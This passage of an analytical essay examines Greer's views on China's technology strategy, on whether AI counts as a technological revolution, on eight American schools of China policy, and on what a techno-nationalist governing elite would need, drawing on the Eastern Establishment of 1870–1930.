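He relied on Vaclav Smil, an energy scholar who argues that people still live in the civilization that inventors created between 1867 and 1914. Their inventions included electric motors, steam turbines, internal combustion engines, reinforced concrete and synthetic ammonia. According to Smil, the best engineers of 1800 would have found the electrical system of 1900 almost incomprehensible, but Thomas Edison would recognize nearly all the main parts of a power grid from the late twentieth century.

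Greer therefore counted a new technology as revolutionary if it gave people new materials to build with, new ways to move things or new sources of energy. He argued that growth of 10% a year or more means changing the physical basis of a whole society, as when people replaced mud with concrete and wood with steel. In 2022 he was "bearish" on supercomputers because he thought that, like other information technology, they only coordinate and adjust existing ways of producing things. He was more hopeful about nanotechnology and bioengineered materials, but said he lacked the technical knowledge to judge how close any breakthrough was.

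Smil's history also conflicts with the Party's, in which technological revolutions recur. Smil thinks steam mattered mainly because it prepared the way for electricity, and he thinks little of the digital revolution. That leaves only one great change, and Greer wrote that such a moment was unlikely to be repeated, which would make the first bet a poor one.

By 2024 Greer had accepted that AI could cause a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but only if it "unlocks advances in more fundamental industries, such as energy or materials science". His example was a future in which builders replace the steel in skyscrapers with synthetic spider silk. He added that most people who predict great economic effects from AI are not talking about advances of this kind.

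In *On AI, biology, and China's prospects for…*, the blogger Calvin McCarter responded to this scepticism about digital technology. He summarized his case in a comment on Greer's post, arguing that AI is the most likely way to get the physical advances Greer wants. Those advances will require better models of complex physical systems, which he thought only AI could provide. He also thought China and the United States were fairly evenly matched in using AI for this purpose. He and Greer can therefore agree to judge AI by whether it produces physical advances, and disagree only about how likely it is to do so.

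Another objection is to Greer's test itself. If AI mainly replaces human labour, it could raise output a great deal while people still build with steel and concrete. Under Greer's test, that would count as better organization, however large the effect on incomes.

Greer's test also separates scientific ability from economic effect. An AI system that solves hard problems in mathematics or physics does more than adjust existing production, which is how he described information technology in 2022. But by his test, its proofs and calculations would count only once they led to a new material, form of transport or source of energy.

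Laboratory work may be the next obstacle, because someone still has to make and test what a model generates. If ideas become easy to generate and testing stays slow, countries with many laboratories, instruments and engineers will have an advantage. Greer's speech describes China as such a country. Many of its research groups have 30 or 40 people, and local governments that once competed to build roads now spend on scientific equipment. AI could improve China's chances on the second bet even if American companies build the best models.

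### Is AI still one item on a long list?

In 2024 Greer warned readers that China's plan was "not all about AI". When senior leaders spoke of the coming revolution, they named AI alongside materials science, plant breeding, neuroscience, quantum computing, green energy and aerospace, and Xi did not rank any above the others. The idea of this revolution was also years older than the excitement about chatbots.

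That description of the list is now out of date. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on China's industrial policy for AI, also finds more than fifty but calls this nearly five times the earlier frequency, so the two counts of the 2021 plan must differ. Paul Triolo goes further and calls AI "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation".

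The plan still gives AI a different role than American companies do. The government's main programme, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through science, industry, public services and administration. It targets 70% "deep integration" in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030, although it is unclear what these percentages would measure. Chinese officials are treating AI much as earlier governments treated electricity, as something that makes other industries more productive. This is fairly close to Greer's view that AI's importance depends on what it does for more fundamental industries.

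AGI plays only a small part in these documents. The writer Johanna Costigan points out in the DigiChina forum that the 2026 Government Work Report does not mention it. The Five-Year Plan encourages only the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". She reads this as a longer-term goal that Beijing thinks worth pursuing but will not stake the future on. American Affairs likewise concludes that the central government has not committed itself to any single path. Some start-ups, such as Moonshot and Zhipu, want to reach AGI by building larger language models, while other Chinese researchers think it will come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world.

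Even so, according to an essay in American Affairs, there are new reasons to believe that Party officials take seriously the prospect of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. If the essay is right, at least some people in the Party now see AI as a different kind of technology from the others on Xi's list, such as plant breeding and aerospace, which raise no such prospect.

Greer has not revised his 2024 assessment to reflect this. AI has a minor part in his 2026 speech. He uses it mainly for the analogy about trends, and his examples of Chinese success are batteries, robots and reactors.

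### The "AI race"

Many Americans describe the competition with China as a race that the first country to reach AGI will win. In the interview with Schneider and colleagues, Greer placed this view at one extreme of opinion around Trump, where people think that only AI matters and that "everything else falls into place" if America wins. People at the other extreme want America to make everything for itself, including T-shirts. Greer said that most people fell somewhere in between. He was describing other people's views, and does not appear to have published his own on AGI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek or whether export controls work.

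If Greer is right that China is trying to lead in a whole group of technologies, an American lead in AI models would not be enough to defeat the plan. The United States could reach AGI first and still depend on China for batteries and robots. An AI lead might be enough if AI speeds up research in all the other fields, as McCarter expects. The country with the best models might then pull ahead in materials and energy as well, provided that it could build what the models designed and that its competitors did not soon have models just as good.

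Beijing thinks it is competing. The AI Plus programme does not mention the United States, but Chorzempa finds that the Five-Year Plan refers to "fierce international competition" and to winning "the strategic initiative". But most of its targets are for how widely Chinese industry uses AI. An American who compares only the two countries' best models could conclude that China is losing even if it is meeting its own goals.

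## What does Greer think the United States lacks?

Greer finds no agreement in the United States on a single goal like the one he says China's leaders have given their whole system. Officials in Washington who support the same China policy often want different things from it. He thinks technology industry leaders have the money to shape the country but no serious plan for doing so.

### Eight schools of thought on China

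Greer based *Obscurity By Design* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, March 2025) on four years of public argument among Trump's supporters and more than thirty off-the-record interviews with congressional aides, think-tank researchers, former Trump officials and nominees for posts in the second administration. They agreed that China was America's most important foreign-policy problem, that trade with it had weakened American industry, and that the United States needed some mix of tariffs, export controls, capital controls and industrial policy.

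Officials disagreed about what these measures were for. One might want a tariff to correct the trade balance, while another might want it to protect a strategic industry, weaken the Chinese government or gain leverage in another negotiation. Greer expected events to force the administration to choose among these goals.

Greer separated the geopolitical and economic debates because most people followed only one. Someone who worked on economic policy said of the military balance, "I export all of my thinking on that to Bridge Colby", meaning the defence strategist Elbridge Colby.

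In the geopolitical debate, people disagree about how much money, talent and political will the United States can still muster, and about whether it should pursue power alone or also defend certain values. In the economic debate, they disagree about whether to compete at the frontier of technology or rebuild manufacturing as a whole, and about whether to trust federal agencies with the job. The possible answers produce eight schools of thought, which Greer describes as intellectual constructs rather than organized factions.

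| School | What its members believe | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Primacists | Power decides, and America can build more of it | A larger military and the existing alliances |
| Prioritizers | Power decides, and America has too little to spread around | A focus on deterring China, leading to a stable détente |
| Crusaders | The conflict is between democracy and authoritarian rule | An American-led order and no permanent compromise with Beijing |
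| Culture Warriors | The liberal order abroad serves the progressive establishment at home | A modest foreign policy and some form of détente |
| Industrialists | Government can rebuild American industry | Targeted support for manufacturing in general |
| Techno-nationalists | Government can help, but money and time are short | Public support for selected advanced technologies |
| Trade Warriors | Manufacturing matters, but bureaucrats can't manage it | Tariffs, which need few staff and give leverage abroad |
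| Dynamists | Regulation holds back American technology | Deregulation, fewer federal employees and freer trade with allies |

"Techno-nationalist" is a narrower label here than in Greer's other writing, since the Dynamists also want technology to make America stronger.

People who favour the technological frontier point to Silicon Valley, which produced much of America's recent growth, and to Europe, whose productivity has fallen behind. They fear that the next group of giant companies will be Chinese. People who favour manufacturing answer that new industries grow out of old ones. China makes solar panels and electric cars well partly because it first made liquid-crystal displays and iPhones. They add that a long war would require steel and ships, and that voters in the Rust Belt might abandon a China policy that enriched only California.

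Trump had endorsed none of these programmes in detail, and Greer thinks the vagueness was deliberate. Trump believes an unpredictable president is harder to challenge. When the Wall Street Journal's editors asked him about Taiwan, he said Xi would not dare attack because Xi knew Trump was crazy. A published strategy would also settle disputes among his subordinates in advance, and Trump likes them to disagree so that he can "pick the winner of each battle", as a member of his transition team told Greer.

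Greer noticed that these arguments were mostly about what American government could do and whom the economy should serve, rather than about China. His interviewees could discuss how Beijing might respond to an American policy when he asked, some of them thoughtfully, but none raised the subject unprompted. For most of the economic schools, he wrote, the Communist Party could collapse tomorrow without changing the policies they wanted. The interviews are confidential, so nobody else can check how he led the conversations, but people with firm forecasts of Chinese behaviour would presumably have mentioned them.

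The administration's later record doesn't match any one school. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. No one could have predicted this from Greer's schools, because he had listed chip controls among the disputes that don't follow the divisions between them. The decision does illustrate the conflict of aims he described, since officials who wanted the controls to slow China down saw them used to raise revenue instead.

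The Dynamists were successful at first in domestic AI policy. In *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment*, an essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Geoff Kabaservice (2026) wrote that the administration had until recently left AI companies alone, partly because it thought regulation would help China. But the administration cut university research and federal science agencies, which a Techno-nationalist would want to protect. The Pentagon also tried to punish the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its model in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance.

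Greer predicted that every school would have some influence and that no victory would last. That has held up, but almost any record would be consistent with it. The map is more useful for working out who will support a decision, and why, than for predicting what Trump will decide.

### What a governing class needs

The "tech right", the technologists who gave Trump's 2024 campaign money and ideas, has tense relations with other Republicans. Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska, who works for him, tried to give the tech industry a public philosophy in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They argue that Silicon Valley's engineers owe their fortunes to the United States but waste their talent on consumer conveniences when they should be working on national problems.

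Greer mostly agreed with this complaint, but in The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes* he called the book by far the most disappointing he had read in 2025. Karp and Zamiska praise the patriotic engineers of the past without asking what made them patriotic. They also call for reasserting national values without naming any. Greer wanted to shout at Karp, "Tell me something you actually believe!"

His own answer is historical. In American Affairs' *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite*, he wrote that a governing class needs three things:

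- a political coalition that it is loyal to and can influence
- an economic base that makes its members rich and gives them common interests
- institutions, rituals and customs that set it apart from the rest of the country

The coalition and the wealth give the class power. The common interests and the customs allow its members to act together.

His example is the "Eastern Establishment", the Northeastern elite that he thinks led American business and government from about 1870 to 1930. Before the Civil War, leading families had stronger ties to their states than to the nation. Well into the 1870s more than 70% of Harvard's students came from New England, and in 1860 at most half a dozen railroads crossed a state border. The war ruined the Southern planters, who had opposed industry and national integration. It also brought Northern politicians and officers together with the industrialists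 and bankers who supplied the Union army, and over the next decades these groups became one class.

The Establishment could not win elections alone, so it relied on a coalition, the Republican Party, and shared the benefits of its programme with prosperous Midwestern farmers, many of them Union veterans, and with small-town business owners and Protestant clergy in the Northeast. High tariffs protected both big steel companies and small wool manufacturers, and the revenue paid for veterans' pensions. During one budget shortfall, the banker J. P. Morgan lent $2.5 million of his own money to keep the pensions going.

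In return, the industrialists got a national market. Republican majorities in Congress granted more than 120 million acres to railroad and telegraph companies. In 1886, the Supreme Court barred states from regulating interstate commerce. Republican presidents had appointed all nine justices. Federal judges also let the managers of failing railroads keep control and write off debts, where earlier courts would have broken up the lines. Sixty-eight companies went through this process between 1885 and 1900, cutting their fixed charges by an average of 34%.

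National industry provided the economic base. Railroads needed to coordinate hundreds of trains across several states, so they invented the modern corporation, with its layers of salaried managers. Price wars then made it hard to earn a return on expensive new machinery. Financiers such as Morgan responded by merging competitors, reducing 4,277 industrial firms to 257 between 1897 and 1904. The profits helped keep Republicans in office, where they maintained the laws that made those profits possible.

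The third requirement became urgent in the 1880s, when children with no memory of the war began to grow up. Wealthy families founded boarding schools such as Groton (1884) and Hotchkiss (1892) to teach their children discipline, patriotism and physical courage. By 1880 Harvard was holding its entrance examination as far away as California. Social clubs and marriages also helped meet the requirement. For example, John Hay, who served in Theodore Roosevelt's cabinet, never worked for a company, but he had married the daughter of an Ohio railroad magnate.

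### Why money and books are not enough

Today's technologists are already wealthy. Greer compares them to the richest Americans before the Civil War, who distrusted national government and invested wherever returns were highest, whatever the political consequences. In a January 2026 interview that Kabaservice quotes, Greer said that some people in Silicon Valley had a "tactical alliance" with Trump's movement, but that few of them felt obliged to look after particular parts of the country in exchange for support on matters such as energy for data centres.

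Karp and Zamiska's one concrete proposal for binding engineers to the nation is to restore a core curriculum in Western civilization at leading universities. Greer calls this "thin gruel". John Calhoun, the South's leading defender of slavery and states' rights, had read Plato and Homer, and reading them did not make him a nationalist. In American Affairs, Greer argues that the Establishment first gained its public spirit by fighting a war together, then passed it on through a lifetime of schooling and social discipline. Technologists also already have a shared literature, which Greer wrote about in "The Silicon Valley Canon" (August 2024). The subtitle calls it the *paideia* of the tech elite, using the Greek word for an education that forms character.

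The Establishment's decline supports his doubts about education. The conservative writer Helen Andrews had argued that the Establishment collapsed because a few universities changed their admissions rules. Greer replied in *35 Theses on the WASPs*, a blog post of January 2026, that it had already lost most of its power before those changes. The Depression discredited its leadership, wiped out many smaller family fortunes and kept Republicans from winning elections for a generation. The New Deal then moved money and influence to the South and West. Greer calls admissions policy a "lagging indicator". If he is right, a new elite that began by founding schools would be starting with the part that is least useful without the others.

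In the same post, Greer told technologists, "Your problem is that you are not properly ambitious." He meant that they try to build companies when they could be building laws, alliances and institutions for their grandchildren to inherit.

Greer has since become more worried about the coalition Trump built in 2024. In *Why Can't We See the Cause of our Defeat?* (The Scholar's Stage, 2026), he called corruption that coalition's greatest enemy. He argued that corrupt governments struggle to carry out coherent policies and that populist voters desert a leader who lets the rich take advantage of them. In another 2026 post, he wrote that he suspected the people who run and finance AI labs had badly underestimated the chance that politics would slow or even stop their work.

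Yglesias (2026), a political commentator, reported that several AI executives had told him privately that they expected anti-AI populism. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), technology leaders were putting tens of millions of dollars into political action committees to shape AI policy. Greer's history suggests that this spending will achieve less than building a coalition would. Yglesias thinks that opponents of data centres worry mainly about local effects. If he is right, companies could win some of them over by offering their towns something in return, much as Republicans once won support with pensions and wool tariffs.

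### Did the Establishment really govern?

Kabaservice thinks Greer exaggerates how united and powerful this elite was. Its companies fought each other bitterly and often couldn't agree internally. The president of Corning Glass Works refused to hire college graduates or automate light bulb production, and his sons had to do both secretly. Populists, Progressives and labour unions resisted corporate power throughout the period. Republican presidents did too, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil.

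A reader of Greer's blog objected that no single elite could have been in charge, because states had their own banking, corporate and railroad laws, cities ran their own utilities, and local party machines answered to nobody in New York.

Greer replied that he had called the Establishment a governing class, not a ruling class. It was perhaps the strongest voice in the coalition that won most often, and for much of the period it couldn't control New York City. But it usually got its way on the questions it cared about most. The farmers' revolts failed, the gold standard survived, tariffs stayed high, and courts struck down most serious state resistance to national industry. Greer wanted technologists to notice that the Establishment also needed a majority of voters to trust it. The reader answered that the Establishment's victories were federal, whereas most of the law that affected daily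 life came from the states.

The reply is a partial retreat from the American Affairs essay, which says that this elite "guided America's development for more than seventy years". His advice to technologists still holds, because an elite that could impose its will would not have needed the farmers and veterans. The evidence of resistance therefore helps explain why the coalition was necessary. That evidence is a bigger problem for the idea that the Establishment's programme caused America's industrial rise, because much of that rise may have come from local firms and governments that the Establishment never directed.

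### A party or the whole nation?

Kabaservice wants technologists to imitate a later elite, the one that held office between 1940 and 1970. The Depression had humbled its members, and they had come to accept higher taxes and some regulation. Their model was Henry Stimson, who served as secretary of war under both Republican and Democratic presidents. Economic output per person grew faster in those decades than between 1870 and 1940, and Americans were more equal. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, business leaders lobbied for better schools and more efficient government, and federal research funding rose tenfold over the next decade.

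Kabaservice therefore wants the technology industry to stay nonpartisan, because tying itself to Trump's Republicans would give Democrats a reason to punish it when they return to power. Greer thinks an elite can't lead without a coalition. American politics is more polarized now than in Stimson's time, which makes taking sides both riskier and harder to avoid. The mid-century elite had also inherited its schools, companies and reputation from the partisan generation before it. Its example shows that an established elite can serve both parties, but it is weaker evidence that a new one could start that way.

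Frank Hecker, who has spent most of his career at Silicon Valley companies, accepted Greer's three requirements in *The technologists who would rule* and tried to work out how technologists could meet them. He thinks neither major party suits them, because nativists have too much influence in one and opponents of growth in the other. He imagines a "Prosperity Party" that would endorse sympathetic candidates from both. These candidates would appear on the ballot under its name as well as their own party's and combine the votes, which only New York and Connecticut generally allow. A policy society modelled on the Federalist Society, the conservative lawyers' network, would train officials, and new private schools and Stanford would educate the next generation.

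Hecker also noticed that Greer's essay leaves out the Episcopal Church, where rich families met every week and heard about their duty to the poor. He could not think of a modern equivalent. He doubts that any of this will happen, because the original elite formed by winning a war for the nation's survival. Greer does not say what could take the war's place. Greer criticizes Karp and Zamiska for offering no roadmap, but his own essay is much more specific about how the old elite arose than about what a new one should do first. Hecker hoped Greer would write something with advice for the present.

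### The lost habit of organizing

In "Lessons from the 19th Century", a post on The Scholar's Stage, Greer also wrote that ordinary Americans once had very capable institutions and an extraordinary sense that they could solve their own problems. "That people is gone," he concluded, because the social conditions that produced them have disappeared.

His American Affairs essay illustrates this with citizens in the Civil War who organized without waiting for a government department to act. Days after the war began, prominent New Yorkers formed a committee that repaired sabotaged railway lines, supported soldiers' families and raised sixty regiments. A club in Philadelphia equipped nine more. Volunteers in the Sanitary Commission trained thousands of nurses.

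In "On Cultures That Build" (2020), Greer argued that Americans used to ask how they could make something happen but now ask, "how do we get management to take our side?" He called this a learned response. People who spend their lives in large organizations get results by appealing to whoever is in charge, so they have little practice at starting something themselves.

This loss is wider than a decline in state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. The two are connected because a government recruits its officials from the public and depends on local groups for much of its work, but they don't always rise and fall together. The United States of the 1950s was a country of big corporations and government departments, yet Kabaservice points out that it created NASA and the national highway network. Management evidently didn't stop that generation from building, though Greer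 could answer that its leaders had grown up with older habits.

His argument about management is also in tension with his praise for the Eastern Establishment. In American Affairs, he credits that class with creating the managerial corporation, which moved decisions from scattered local businesses to salaried officials. So the elite he wants technologists to learn from helped build the kind of society in which, in his account, people forgot how to organize themselves.

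In his Scholar's Stage post on Karp's book, Greer wrote that he did not see how the remedy he suggests, a new governing elite, could form in less than several generations. But the Techno-nationalists he interviewed in Washington thought the country might have only a few years to prepare for a conflict with China, and China's leaders believe the next technological revolution has already begun.
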